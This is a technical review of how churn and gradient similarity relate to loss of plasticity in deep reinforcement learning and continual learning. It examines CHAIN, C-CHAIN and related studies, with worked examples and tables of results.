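Q-learning programs have one network, but actor-critic programs have two. A value network estimates future reward, and a policy network chooses actions that the value network rates highly. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, argue that churn in each network feeds the other:

1. A training step on the value network changes its estimates in states outside the batch. A step on the policy network likewise changes its actions in states outside the batch.
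2. The changed estimates alter which direction of change in the action looks like an improvement, so they alter what the policy network learns next. The changed actions alter the value that the program assigns to those states.
3. The next training step uses these altered values and actions to compute its targets and gradients, so it moves the parameters in a different direction and causes more churn.

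Suppose the program receives a reward of 1, the network estimates the value of the next state as 10, and the discount on future reward is 0.99. The target for the current state is $1+0.99\times10=10.9$. If an update on unrelated states happens to raise the estimate for the next state to 10.5, the target rises to about 11.4. The network then trains towards the higher target, although there is no new data about either state.

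Tang and Berseth show that each link exists, but not that the errors must grow. They leave a theoretical analysis under concrete assumptions to future work. In their simulated robot experiments, churn increased with the number of updates and then levelled off. They suspect that target networks, which are slowly updated copies used to compute the targets, limit this growth.

They also use churn to explain a known problem with PPO, an algorithm that trains a policy directly. PPO reuses each round of data for many updates and is meant to keep the probability of each action close to what it was when the data was collected. It enforces this limit only on the states in the current batch, so an update can push the policy past the limit in other states.

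*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) gives a different explanation for why PPO exceeds the limit. PPO enforces the limit by setting the gradient to zero once a probability has moved too far, so after one overly large step there may be no gradient to bring it back. PPO stayed within the limit when it made a single pass over each round of data, whereas Tang and Berseth's PPO made ten. The two explanations are compatible, since churn could carry a probability past the limit and the missing gradient could leave it there.

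### Does reducing churn help?

Tang and Berseth's method, CHAIN, adds a penalty for churn to the usual loss. At each step it draws a second batch $B$ and compares the network's current outputs on it with those from one update earlier. For a value network $Q$, with states $s$ and actions $a$, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(s,a)\in B}\big(Q_{\theta_t}(s,a)-Q_{\theta_{t-1}}(s,a)\big)^2$$

For a policy network, CHAIN penalises the distance between the old and new actions, or between their probability distributions. It uses the change made by the last step as a stand-in for the change the coming step will make, which isn't known yet.

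CHAIN was tested with six algorithms on 20 tasks in which the program learns by acting and 8 datasets of recorded behaviour. It reduced churn and improved DoubleDQN's scores on simplified Atari games and PPO's scores on most simulated robot tasks. In the actor-critic algorithms TD3 and SAC, penalising policy churn often helped, while penalising value churn helped only slightly. Applying both penalties with the same settings didn't easily produce a larger gain.

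CHAIN helped most with bigger networks, which had more policy churn under PPO. At four times the usual network width, it raised the average score from 3,014 to 4,917 on a simulated ant, from 2,998 to 4,831 on a humanoid, and from 3,795 to 4,668 on a two-legged walker.

These results support the claim that churn can harm learning, but they are weaker evidence for the chain effect. IQL, one of the algorithms for recorded data, trains its value network without using the policy, so the two networks can't keep increasing each other's churn. CHAIN still raised IQL's average score on five of six datasets, whichever network's churn it penalised, although most of these gains were small relative to the variation between runs.

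Taking smaller steps is a simpler way to reduce churn. Tang and Berseth tried this with two algorithms, and the table gives each algorithm's average final scores.

| Learning rate | TD3, walker | TD3, ant | DoubleDQN, Asterix | DoubleDQN, Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4,059 | 3,069 | 15.05 | 49.21 |
| Half | 2,775 | 2,409 | 19.26 | 55.83 |
| One tenth | 1,314 | 1,024 | 16.20 | 49.20 |

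The CHAIN paper concludes that lowering the learning rate doesn't solve the problem. This is clearly true for TD3, which learned much less at lower rates. But halving the rate improved DoubleDQN's score by 28% on one game and 13% on the other, so some of CHAIN's benefit for DoubleDQN may come from compensating for a learning rate that was too high.

### Helpful and harmful changes

*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* measured how an update on one moment of an Atari game changed the loss at moments up to 30 steps before or after it, to separate helpful churn from harmful churn. When the targets came from a network that had already learned the game, an update also reduced the loss at moments within about ten steps. With ordinary Q-learning, in which the network helps set its own targets, this benefit was less than a tenth as large and faded faster.

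*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that an update on one state had little effect on other states in networks that learned values from their own estimates, but a large effect in networks trained directly as policies. Even when updates change the values of other states only slightly, the greedy actions there can change rapidly, because a small change in value can flip the action when the top two actions have nearly equal values.

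Inconsistent targets may explain the weak coupling. Suppose a network's estimates for six successive states are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, with no rewards and no discount, so the target for each state is the estimate for the next. Each of the first five estimates is 1 too low, and raising one helps its neighbours too. If the estimates are instead 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors are the same size but alternate in sign, so any update moves about half the states the wrong way. On Ms. Pac-Man, networks scored much worse when they had both large gradient dot products and errors that often changed sign between neighbouring states.

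Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, measured an update's interference directly, as the average rise in squared error over a sample of past experience, counted as zero if the error fell. They then compared interference in the worst 10% of training periods with the worst drops in performance on two small control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm.

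Liu and colleagues found that, among 360 programs with target networks, those with more interference tended to have larger drops in performance. They learned little from another 360 without target networks, which were too unstable to compare usefully. They did not control for exploration or the mix of data in the buffer, and they note that other factors also affected performance. However, networks they trained to reduce interference were more stable and usually scored higher. Directly maximising the dot product between loss gradients reduced interference less.

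The studies found different effects of network size. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, networks with larger hidden layers had more interference. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* found smaller gradient dot products in larger networks that learned by Q-learning, but larger ones in larger classifiers. Liu and colleagues measured increases in error, whereas the earlier study measured the similarity of output gradients. A network's output gradients can become less similar while its updates increase error more, if its errors grow or more often have opposite signs.

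### What churn says about gradient similarity

Churn depends on the learning rate and the size of the errors as well as on gradient similarity. Suppose two networks each take a step on one example with a learning rate of 0.01. In the first, the dot product with another example's gradient is 0.9 and the error is 0.1, so the output on the other example changes by 0.0009. In the second, the dot product is 0.1 but the error is 2, so the output on the other example changes by 0.002, more than twice as much.

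Low churn doesn't imply dissimilar gradients either. If a batch contains two examples with errors of 1 and −1, and their output gradients have the same dot product with a third example's output gradient, their effects on the third example cancel out.

Lowering the learning rate during training can also make churn fall over time. In a preliminary DeepMind experiment with an actor-critic program on Atari, churn fell to zero as the learning rate did, which would have happened whatever the gradients were. Tang and Berseth also attribute the decline of churn in PPO to the falling learning rate.

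The optimiser also affects how an update changes outputs elsewhere. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* found that, in Atari experiments, an update with Adam reduced the loss at nearby time steps, while one with RMSProp slightly increased it. Both optimisers rescale each parameter's step, but only Adam used momentum in these experiments. Momentum carries earlier gradients into the current step, so some of the change after a batch comes from previous batches.

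After a plain gradient descent step on a single example, dividing the change in another output by the change in the output on the trained example cancels the learning rate and the error. He and Su used this ratio to study local elasticity. It equals the cosine between the two outputs' gradients times the ratio of the gradients' lengths, so measuring the cosine alone still requires computing the gradients. Tang and Berseth derived their churn formula from the kernel but measured changes in outputs, and the DeepMind researchers counted changes in actions.

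*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* computes dot products between output gradients and reports that on Atari they stayed roughly constant after the first few epochs of training. Each of those networks learned a single game, whereas reports of gradients becoming more similar come mainly from networks trained on one task after another.

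## Do networks that lose plasticity have more similar gradients?

Testing this link requires measuring both how similar a network's gradients are and how well the same network learns something new. Most of the direct evidence comes from two papers led by Clare Lyle at Google DeepMind. Other researchers have traced loss of plasticity to different changes inside the network.

### Networks that stop learning

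Dohare and colleagues trained the network for 250 passes through 1,200 images for each pair of classes in the ImageNet experiment described earlier, where accuracy fell from 89% to 77%. They repeated the sequence of tasks 30 times at each learning rate, and the network ended up performing poorly at every rate. The largest of the three rates they plot gave the best accuracy on the first two tasks, but accuracy at that rate ended below the linear network's. At the smaller rates, accuracy rose over the early tasks and then fell to just above the linear network's level. Many other network designs and optimisers produced the same rise and fall.

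They also built Permuted MNIST, a test that needs less compute, from 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Each task applies one new rearrangement of the pixels to every image, and a network is trained on up to 800 tasks in sequence.

Loss of plasticity also occurs in reinforcement learning. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that programs trained on a repeating cycle of Atari games lost the ability to learn good policies. Fewer of the networks' units were active as training went on, which contributed to shrinking gradients. This finding is about the length of the gradients rather than the angle between them.

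### What the gradient matrices look like

Lyle and colleagues (2023) asked whether gradient descent itself makes a network harder to train, or whether any movement away from the starting parameters would do the same. They trained one copy of a network by Q-learning on a toy problem that rewards naming a handwritten digit, and moved a second copy by random steps of the same length. They then gave both copies the task of shifting their current outputs by random amounts, and computed the cosines between the loss gradients of 512 examples. Negative cosines appeared only in the trained network.

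The random shifts make these cosines easier to interpret than most cosines between loss gradients. For a network with one output, the loss gradient on each example is the output gradient multiplied by a random number. The cosine between two loss gradients is therefore the cosine between the output gradients, with its sign flipped if the two random numbers have opposite signs. If every pair of output gradients had a cosine of 0.9, about half of the loss-gradient cosines would be 0.9 and half −0.9. Perpendicular output gradients would give cosines of zero. The negative cosines therefore indicate stronger coupling between examples, although the two kinds of cosine match in size only approximately for a network with several outputs.

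The same paper examined programs learning 57 Atari games, with three runs per game. In Freeway, a program tends either to reach the maximum score or to learn nothing. Every run that made progress had a matrix with most of its weight on the diagonal, and every run that failed kept the nearly parallel gradients it had started with.

This close match isn't evidence that gradients grow more alike as plasticity declines. In several games the gradients began nearly parallel and became more independent later, and the networks whose gradients stayed nearly parallel longest struggled to start learning. The failed Freeway runs could not have lost plasticity, because they never had it. Learning could also spread the gradients out, since a program that has begun to score reaches more varied situations. Lyle and colleagues leave open whether the parallel gradients are a symptom or a cause.

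Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested this more closely in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*. They computed the empirical NTK, which uses output gradients, on a batch of 64 inputs for one untrained network and three that had lost plasticity in different ways.

| Network | What it had trained on | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Nothing | The reference, with weak coupling |
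| Trained on offset targets | Targets whose average was large relative to their spread, for a few hundred steps | Close to a diagonal matrix plus a matrix of rank 1 |
| ReLU, with many dead units | A sequence of random labellings of the same images | Blocks of strongly coupled inputs |
| Leaky ReLU, which has no dead units | The same kind of sequence | Similar but less extreme |

The cosines between gradients were larger in absolute value in all three damaged networks than in the untrained one, and the gradients' lengths varied more between inputs. The off-diagonal part of each kernel was approximately low-rank.

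This is the most direct evidence for the correlation, but it consists of heat maps of four networks. Three were chosen because they had lost plasticity, and the fourth was untrained. None had trained for a long time and could still learn, so the comparison can't show whether the pattern comes from losing plasticity or simply from training.

### Why fitting a simple task makes gradients similar

The offset experiment shows how ordinary learning can align gradients. Lyle and colleagues (2024) trained networks to match random targets for a set of images, after adding a constant of 0, 8, 16 or 32 to every target, and then trained them on new random targets. The larger the first constant, the worse the networks did on the new targets, whether or not those also had an offset. Large targets that averaged zero did not have this effect.

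These networks produced the large constant in their outputs through a single feature direction that every image shared, rather than by raising the output bias, a parameter that adds the same amount to every output. The largest singular value of the feature matrix grew from about $10^3$ with no offset to about $10^8$ with an offset of 100. Q-learning can produce similarly large targets without an added offset. If a program can earn a reward of 1 at every step and the discount is 0.99, its value estimates approach 100.

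As a small example of the effect on gradients, suppose the output weights are fixed at $(1,0,0)$ and two examples have features $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, so both outputs are 0 and the output-layer gradients are perpendicular. If gradient descent can adjust the features freely, it moves them only along the output weights. With a target of 3 for both examples, the features become $(3,1,0)$ and $(3,0,1)$, and the cosine between the output-layer gradients rises from 0 to 0.9. With a target of 100, it rises to 0.9999.

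This network learned exactly what the first task required, but it learns slowly when the next task requires one output to rise by 1 and the other to fall by 1. Training on the first task changed the eigenvalues of the output-layer kernel from 1 and 1 to 19 and 1. At a learning rate of 1, the original network would have removed the whole error in one step. The trained network is unstable at any rate above about 0.105, and at its best fixed rate each step removes only 10% of the error.

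Classification has a similar effect. Examples with the same label need the same change in output, so training pushes their features in the same direction and their gradients become more alike. Any network that has fitted a simple task should therefore have more similar gradients than an untrained one, even if it learns the next task well. Dohare and colleagues' networks, for instance, often improved over the first few tasks. A fair test would compare networks that trained for equally long on the same tasks but differ in how well they learn afterwards.

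### Dead units, growing weights and other causes

Several other properties change over long training, and any of them could slow learning. Lyle and colleagues (2023) tested four: the size of the weights, the rank of the weight matrices, the rank of the features and the share of inactive units. They trained 128 deep Q-learning agents on toy problems built from images and regularly gave each agent's network the random-target test described earlier.

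All four properties correlated positively with plasticity in some problems and negatively in others. Larger weights, for example, went with greater plasticity loss on colour photographs and slightly less on handwritten digits. The paper concludes that none of the four is the cause, reasoning that a cause should have a consistent effect. It didn't test gradient similarity this way.

Lyle and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper that plasticity loss has several causes. If so, the principle is too strict. Growing weights can harm learning in one network, while in another so many units have died that the weights stop growing. The correlation between weight size and plasticity then changes sign, even though growing weights do harm. In their later experiments, on some problems, removing one cause left another that still destroyed plasticity.

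A ReLU unit dies when its input is negative for every example, because its incoming weights then receive no gradient. The 2024 paper traces many of these deaths to the period just after a task change. The network still assigns high probability to its old answers, and gradient descent reduces that confidence by shrinking the features, which lowers the inputs to many units on all examples at once. Adam makes this worse because its running estimates still reflect the tiny gradients of the finished task, so its first steps on the new task are far too large.

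A unit whose input is positive for every example also reduces the network's ability to treat examples differently, because it passes gradients but acts as a linear function. He and Su's analysis implies that if every unit is active on every example, the coupling between examples is as strong as in a linear network. The 2024 paper proves that the kernel of a fully linearised network can't have a higher rank than the network's inputs. In this case, the gradients are similar because the units have become linear.

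A network can lose plasticity as its weights grow without its gradients becoming any more aligned. Many networks use layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a fixed average and spread. Multiplying the weights that feed into such a layer by 10 leaves its output unchanged but makes the gradient with respect to those weights 10 times shorter. A step of plain gradient descent is then a tenth as long, on weights ten times as large, so it changes their direction by only a hundredth as much, which researchers call a fall in the effective learning rate. These weights' contributions to the kernel also shrink a hundredfold, but the cosines between different samples' gradients with respect to them stay the same.

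In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) argue that networks lose plasticity when the loss stops curving in most directions of parameter space. This curvature is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. They trained networks with four types of activation function on 1,280 digit images and reshuffled the labels for each task. Networks with ReLU and leaky ReLU units lost plasticity, while those with tanh units or no nonlinearity did not.

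Earlier explanations failed on at least one of the four networks. Updates kept growing in the leaky ReLU network, though shrinking updates were supposed to cause the loss of plasticity. Feature rank fell in the tanh network, which kept learning. When Lewandowski and colleagues added a penalty that kept feature rank high, the leaky ReLU network still lost plasticity. But the rank of the Hessian at the start of a new task fell along with plasticity in all their experiments, on handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet.

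This result is closely related to gradient similarity. A full Hessian is too large to compute, so Lewandowski and colleagues approximate it by the sum $\sum_i g_i g_i^\top$ over the loss gradients $g_i$ of individual examples. This sum has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the matrix of dot products between the gradients, so its effective rank measures how many independent directions they cover. But the effective rank can fall either because the gradients have become more aligned or just because their lengths have become more unequal.

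**Spectral collapse.** Prakash and colleagues tracked the Hessian's eigenvalues through the sequence of ImageNet tasks. At the start of task 50, many eigenvalues were clearly positive. By task 300, nearly all were close to zero and only a few stood out. Accuracy tended to be higher on tasks that began with more large eigenvalues. They also prove that the kernel weighted by the curvature of the loss has the same non-zero eigenvalues as a standard approximation to the Hessian, so when one collapses, the other does too.

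Their simplified network shows that plasticity can be lost without similar output gradients. They fixed which ReLU units were active and trained only the first layer, so learning could not change the network's output gradients. They also proved that scrambling the pixels leaves the kernel unchanged when such a network is very wide. The network still lost plasticity on Permuted MNIST. Instead, the weighted kernel collapsed, which also depends on how confident the network's predictions are. They add that learning can fail in this way even when a network's outputs are stable, so low churn doesn't guarantee plasticity.

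**Duplicated units.** In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) explain why some networks don't recover by themselves, proving that gradient descent can't leave certain regions of parameter space, which they call invariant manifolds. These regions contain networks with either frozen units, such as dead ReLU units, or cloned units, which have the same activations and receive the same error signals. Cloned units get matching updates, so they remain clones on every later task.

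To test this, they widened a trained network so that groups of its units were exact copies, then trained it further. The copies stayed identical under ordinary gradient descent, but adding noise to the gradients separated them. In simple networks, a single step with noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start the separation. In vision transformers, a more complex type of image network, the copies also separated, but not far.

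Cloned units and similar examples can occur separately. In a table of activations with one row per example and one column per unit, cloning makes columns identical, while similar output-layer gradients come from similar rows. The rows $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ contain two pairs of cloned units but are perpendicular. The earlier feature vectors $(10,1,0)$ and $(10,0,1)$ contain no clones but have a cosine of 0.99. Cloning does limit how many examples a network can treat independently, because a layer made up of 500 pairs of clones has at most 500 distinct features.

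### Can kernel rank predict what a network will learn?

If similar gradients cause plasticity loss, measuring that similarity should help predict which networks will learn a new task well. Wang and colleagues tested several such measures in May 2026, after proving that high rank doesn't guarantee learning.

Their regression case can be built with 100 examples. The features of the first 98 are perpendicular and equally long, and the features of the last two are all zero. The output weights are also zero, so the network outputs 0 for every example. The targets are 0 for the first 98 examples, 1 for the next and −1 for the last. The effective rank is 98 out of a possible 100, and no two gradients overlap. Training still changes nothing, because the first 98 examples have no error and the last two have no gradient.

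A second case uses two classes of 50 examples. The kernel covers every pattern of errors except the difference between the classes, which the task requires. Gradient descent on the full data makes no progress, even though the effective rank of the features is about 98.6. In both cases, a sufficiently wide, freshly initialised network would very probably remove nearly all of the loss in one step.

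These networks are artificial, so Wang and colleagues also tested real ones. They saved snapshots of small networks during 20 long runs on each of two problems, Permuted MNIST and a regression problem in which one bit of the input flips every 1,000 examples. For every pair of snapshots from a run, they checked how often each measure correctly predicted which would remove the larger fraction of its loss on a new task. They also tested the Permuted MNIST snapshots on scrambled pictures of clothing. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly for a single training step, where guessing would give 50%.

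| Measure | Regression | Permuted MNIST | Clothing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 98.7 | 90.6 | 97.1 |
| Rank of the empirical NTK | 76.5 | not measured | not measured |
| Rank of the Hessian | 73.4 | 82.1 | 85.2 |
| Effective rank of the features | 69.8 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
| Share of active units | 67.1 | 34.6 | 53.4 |

Kernel rank did better than guessing but ordered almost a quarter of the pairs wrongly. The network in the regression test was also very small, with two hidden layers of five units each. Wang and colleagues left kernel rank out of the other tests because it is harder to compare in networks with several outputs.

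Optimisation readiness, their own measure, is the product of the strength of the loss gradient on the new task and its reliability, or how well the gradient from a small batch agrees with the gradient from all the data. It has an advantage over the feature and kernel ranks because it uses the new task's labels, and it comes close to measuring the first training step directly. Its lead over the effective rank of the features was much smaller for 100 steps on Permuted MNIST, at 89.9% against 87.3%.

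When each batch has one example and all gradients have equal length, reliability is the average cosine over all pairs of loss gradients, including each gradient paired with itself. On the clothing pictures, reliability alone ranked 95% of pairs correctly, so networks with more similar loss gradients on the new task tended to learn it better, at least at first. Aligned loss gradients speed up learning because most examples change the parameters in the same direction.

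### Symptoms without the loss

Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, studied training methods that don't use gradients of the loss. One of these, a genetic algorithm, keeps a population of networks, randomly changes their weights and retains the best performers. The researchers compared it with PPO and other methods in 18 settings, including simple control problems, navigation and simulated robots, each with a sequence of 20 tasks. The genetic algorithm had the highest average performance at the end of each task in 10 of the 18 settings.

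The share of inactive units rose with each change of task under PPO but not under the genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm's weights drifted by orders of magnitude, but it was still the most plastic method. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that the symptoms reported in reinforcement learning come from gradient-based training, not from changing tasks alone.

The study shows that large weights don't always prevent a network from learning, but they could still do harm under gradient descent, where they can shorten the gradients that drive learning. Nisioti and colleagues did not measure gradient alignment, which could matter even for a genetic algorithm because a small random change $\delta$ to the parameters changes the output on $x$ by about $g(x)\cdot\delta$. If two gradients of equal length have a cosine of 0.99, a random change typically alters the gap between the two outputs by only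 a tenth as much as it would if the gradients were perpendicular. Measuring alignment in these populations would show whether the most plastic method also has the least similar gradients.

### How well established is the correlation?

Across several kinds of network and task, networks that have lost plasticity often have either strongly coupled output gradients or loss gradients that cover few directions. The evidence doesn't yet support a stronger claim, because none of these studies tests whether the cosine similarity between output gradients predicts how well networks learn later. The closest test used kernel rank instead and found a modest correlation in one very small network.

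The correlation also has clear exceptions. Growing weights can slow learning without changing the cosines, and Prakash and colleagues' simplified network lost plasticity while its output gradients stayed fixed. Fitting a simple task also aligns gradients in a healthy network. This alignment makes some distinctions slow to learn, so the harm depends on whether the next task needs them. High gradient similarity is therefore a reason to test a network on a new task, but only the test can show whether the network has lost plasticity.

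## Does reducing churn or gradient similarity restore the ability to learn?

Correlations between gradient similarity and plasticity can't show which causes the other. If coupling between examples stops a network from learning, weakening the coupling should keep it learning. Tang and colleagues tested this in continual reinforcement learning by penalising churn. Their method nearly doubled PPO's total score on sequences of game levels, but it also affected things other than gradient similarity, and it helped image classifiers little.

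### The feedback-loop argument

Tang and colleagues argue that falling kernel rank and rising churn reinforce each other over a sequence of tasks:

1. A new network starts with fairly independent gradients and learns its first task without trouble.
2. The limited data from one task can usually be fitted by a simple function, and gradient descent prefers simple functions. Such solutions tie many examples together, so the rank of the kernel falls.
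3. Training on the current task also changes the network's outputs on inputs that only later tasks will use. Nothing corrects these changes, because the inputs haven't arrived yet.
4. The next task therefore starts with more similar gradients and with outputs that earlier churn has shifted. Each update now causes more churn, and fitting the new task lowers the rank further.

The second step fits the offset experiment described earlier, in which a simple first task aligned the gradients. The link from similarity to churn follows from the side-effect formula, as long as the gradients don't also get shorter. But the link back from churn to lower rank is a hypothesis that Tang and colleagues don't derive. Their error equation describes how the kernel shapes the errors, not how the errors reshape the kernel. Churn gives the next task a different starting error, which could be smaller or larger.

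### How C-CHAIN works

C-CHAIN, short for Continual Churn Approximated Reduction, applies the earlier CHAIN penalty to sequences of tasks. Like CHAIN, it penalises the change that a step on the training batch causes on a separate reference batch. If $C(\bar x)$ is the churn on a reference example $\bar x$, the extra loss is

$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[C(\bar x)^2\big]$$

With PPO, the penalty applies only to the policy network. Both batches come from the current round of play, so C-CHAIN needs no stored data from earlier tasks and no signal that the task has changed. It therefore can't directly hold outputs steady on inputs from future tasks, where, according to step 3 of the argument, churn causes harm.

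Tang and colleagues differentiate the penalty to find out what it does. Take one training example with gradient $g$ and loss derivative $\ell'$, and one reference example with gradient $\bar g$, and let $k=\bar g\cdot g$. The churn is about $-\eta k\ell'$, so the penalty is $\frac12\eta^2k^2\ell'^2$. Its gradient has two terms:

$$\eta^2 k\,\ell'^2\,\nabla k \;+\; \eta^2 k^2\,\ell'\,\nabla \ell'$$

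The first term pushes the dot product $k$ towards zero. Tang and colleagues call this gradient decorrelation, but a dot product can shrink either because the gradients become closer to orthogonal or because they get shorter.

The second term adjusts the size of the ordinary step. For a squared error, $\ell'$ is the output minus the target, so the gradient of $\ell'$ is $+g$. The paper prints the derivative as the target minus the output, which gives $-g$, although its own error equation uses the correct sign. Tang and colleagues conclude that this term can either slow or speed up ordinary learning, depending on the signs of the kernel entry and the loss derivative. With the sign corrected, the term is $\eta^2k^2\ell' g$, a positive multiple of the ordinary loss gradient $\ell' g$. Adding it with penalty weight $\lambda$ multiplies the ordinary step by $1+\lambda\eta^2k^2$, so it always speeds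 up learning on the training example. This is consistent with the fact that an example with no error left causes no churn. With many training examples, the term weights their gradients unequally, so the combined direction can differ from the ordinary one.

This derivation treats the churn as a function of the coming update. The CHAIN formula given earlier instead compares the current network with a copy from one update before, whose outputs are constants. If C-CHAIN does the same, the gradient of the penalty is $C(\bar x)\,\bar g$, which contains neither of the two terms. A descent step on the penalty would then move the reference output back towards its old value. Tang and colleagues suggest estimating the second derivatives in the first term as future work, which also implies that their method doesn't compute that term directly.

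Suppose two unit-length gradients have a cosine of 0.9, and an update raises the output on the training example by 0.1 and the output on the reference example by 0.09. To cancel the churn, we move the parameters back by $0.09\,\bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the reference example's gradient. This returns the reference output to its old value and takes 0.081 off the training example's gain, leaving 0.019. Although most of the gain is lost, the gap between the two outputs has widened by 0.019 instead of 0.01, so the network has learned to tell the examples apart nearly twice as fast. A churn penalty could therefore help a network distinguish examples with similar gradients faster, without making the gradients any less similar.

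### Results on sequences of tasks

Tang and colleagues built four sequences from simple control problems in Gym and sixteen from ProcGen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. Each control sequence had ten tasks, except MountainCar, which had five, and each task added its own random offset to the agent's observations. Each ProcGen sequence had five levels of one game, with 2 million steps per level. The score is the average return over the whole sequence, so it depends on how fast the agent learns as well as how well it performs at the end.

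The table gives total scores over each collection, averaged over six random seeds per sequence. It also gives average accuracy on two image tests, using three seeds for each test. The reset agent starts every task with a new network. L2 Init penalises weights for moving away from their starting values, weight clipping caps their size, and TRAC is an optimiser that needs no tuning.

| Method | Gym control | ProcGen | Random-label digits | Scrambled digits |
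|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | −1,157 | 55.0 | 15.0% | 64.3% |
| Reset at each task | −147 | 70.8 | – | – |
| Weight clipping | −291 | 57.1 | 43.0% | 82.8% |
| L2 Init | −244 | 73.0 | 86.1% | 80.4% |
| TRAC | −407 | 77.3 | – | – |
| C-CHAIN | −221 | 101.8 | 24.8% | 68.0% |

C-CHAIN had the best score of any continually trained agent in 14 of the 16 ProcGen games. It also had the highest total score on the four control problems, but it was best only on MountainCar. On the other three combined, L2 Init is ahead by about 100 points.

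C-CHAIN also beat the reset agent in all 16 ProcGen games, though narrowly in some. Resetting raised the total by 15.7 points over plain PPO, and C-CHAIN raised it by 46.7. This is surprising if C-CHAIN's benefit comes from preserving plasticity between levels, because the reset agent starts each level with a fresh network. Tang and colleagues explain that the data and targets also change within a level, so even the reset agent loses plasticity while it learns. Alternatively, C-CHAIN may just be a better way to train PPO. The original CHAIN penalty improved PPO on most single robot tasks, which involved no task changes.

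Some results favour the second explanation. In the game Heist, plain PPO scored 2.40 and the reset agent 2.43, so there was almost no loss between levels to repair, yet C-CHAIN scored 3.95. In a sequence of walking and running tasks for a four-legged robot, plain PPO scored 250, the reset agent 235 and C-CHAIN 315. C-CHAIN could also have beaten the reset agent because skills carried over from one task to the next, as Tang and colleagues note for the robot tasks. These scores don't isolate plasticity, as comparing the trained network with a fresh one on a new task would.

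On MountainCar, which requires more exploration, C-CHAIN learned more slowly than plain PPO but kept improving, while PPO later collapsed. Tang and colleagues suggest that reducing churn may slow the spread of exploratory behaviour to new states, which fits the earlier evidence that churn can help programs explore.

### Did C-CHAIN make the gradients less similar?

Tang and colleagues measured the kernel in one game, Starpilot, where C-CHAIN raised the score from 8.0 to 19.7. In every training iteration, they split the agent's latest experience into 100 small batches, computed the gradient of the PPO objective on each, and took all the pairwise dot products. They measured the rank of the resulting matrix as the number of singular values needed to cover 99% of their total. Under plain PPO, the rank was unstable and fell to a low level, while the dot products between different batches grew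 sharply. Under C-CHAIN, the rank stayed high and stable, and those dot products stayed small.

These measurements fit the argument, but they use the loss gradients of whole batches instead of per-example output gradients, so they also depend on the advantages and on how gradients cancel within a batch. C-CHAIN also shrank the diagonal entries, so shorter gradients account for at least part of the drop in the off-diagonal entries. The high rank is better evidence, although rank also depends on how similar the gradients' lengths are. The paper doesn't plot cosines or the churn itself.

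The data can also affect the rank. Nisioti and colleagues tracked the effective rank of the empirical NTK on navigation tasks that switched between a smaller and a larger room. Under every training method, the rank alternated with the room size, because a randomly walking agent sees fewer distinct views in the larger room. In Starpilot, each agent's kernel was computed from its own play. An agent that survives longer may encounter more varied situations, so the higher rank under C-CHAIN could partly result from better play.

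Tang and colleagues also tried to separate the penalty's two effects. They split its gradient into a part parallel to PPO's gradient, to represent the step-size effect, and a perpendicular part, to represent decorrelation. Training with either part alone beat plain PPO on two ProcGen games, Starpilot and Chaser, and the perpendicular part helped more. They conclude that suppressing the off-diagonal entries is critical.

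This shows that C-CHAIN does more than change the step size. But the perpendicular part isn't the same as the decorrelating term, which can also have a component along PPO's gradient. In the example with a cosine of 0.9, pushing the reference output back also produces a perpendicular part, even if the gradients themselves don't change.

### The failure on image classification

C-CHAIN helped least on the two tests with handwritten digits: a 500-task version of Permuted MNIST, and a test in which the network learned 50 sets of 1,200 images with random labels. On random labels, plain training averaged 15% accuracy, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, so there was a lot of plasticity to recover. C-CHAIN's gain over plain training was only about a seventh of L2 Init's.

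Tang and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may accumulate more churn because of the chain effect, in which changes in the value network cause changes in the policy network and vice versa. The digit tasks may also be simple enough to have good solutions near the starting weights, where L2 Init and weight clipping keep the network. The second explanation explains why those two methods did well, but not why C-CHAIN did badly. Neither explanation has been tested, and they call for more experiments in supervised learning.

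If the first explanation is right, churn is a major cause of plasticity loss mainly where a network's outputs help set its own targets. A classifier with fixed labels can lose nearly all its plasticity without this feedback. The result is weaker evidence against the idea that an uneven kernel causes plasticity loss, because L2 Init, the method that did best on random labels, may preserve the kernel in another way. Rosseau and colleagues point out that if a network starts with orthogonal weight matrices, L2 Init keeps them close to orthogonal, which helps keep the kernel even.

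### Other ways to intervene

A network has **dynamical isometry** when each layer passes small changes on without stretching or shrinking them, so that the singular values of each layer's matrix of derivatives stay near 1. As shown earlier, the kernel is a sum over layers of products of activation similarities and sensitivity similarities. Rosseau and colleagues show that in a linear network with orthogonal square weight matrices, both similarities pass through the layers undistorted, so the kernel is proportional to the table of dot products between the inputs. Random inputs with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the kernel for them is nearly even.

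To keep ordinary networks close to this state, they add a penalty on each weight matrix $W$. For a matrix with at least as many rows as columns, it is

$$\|W^\top W-I\|^2=\sum_i(\sigma_i^2-1)^2$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$. Their optimiser, AdamO, applies this penalty separately from Adam's usual update. On 1,000 tasks with scrambled photographs and 200 tasks with random labels, their methods clearly outperformed their rivals, and they had a smaller lead on 1,000 tasks with shuffled class labels. In a cycle of four simplified Atari games repeated 20 times, plain PPO lost its ability to learn and AdamO did not.

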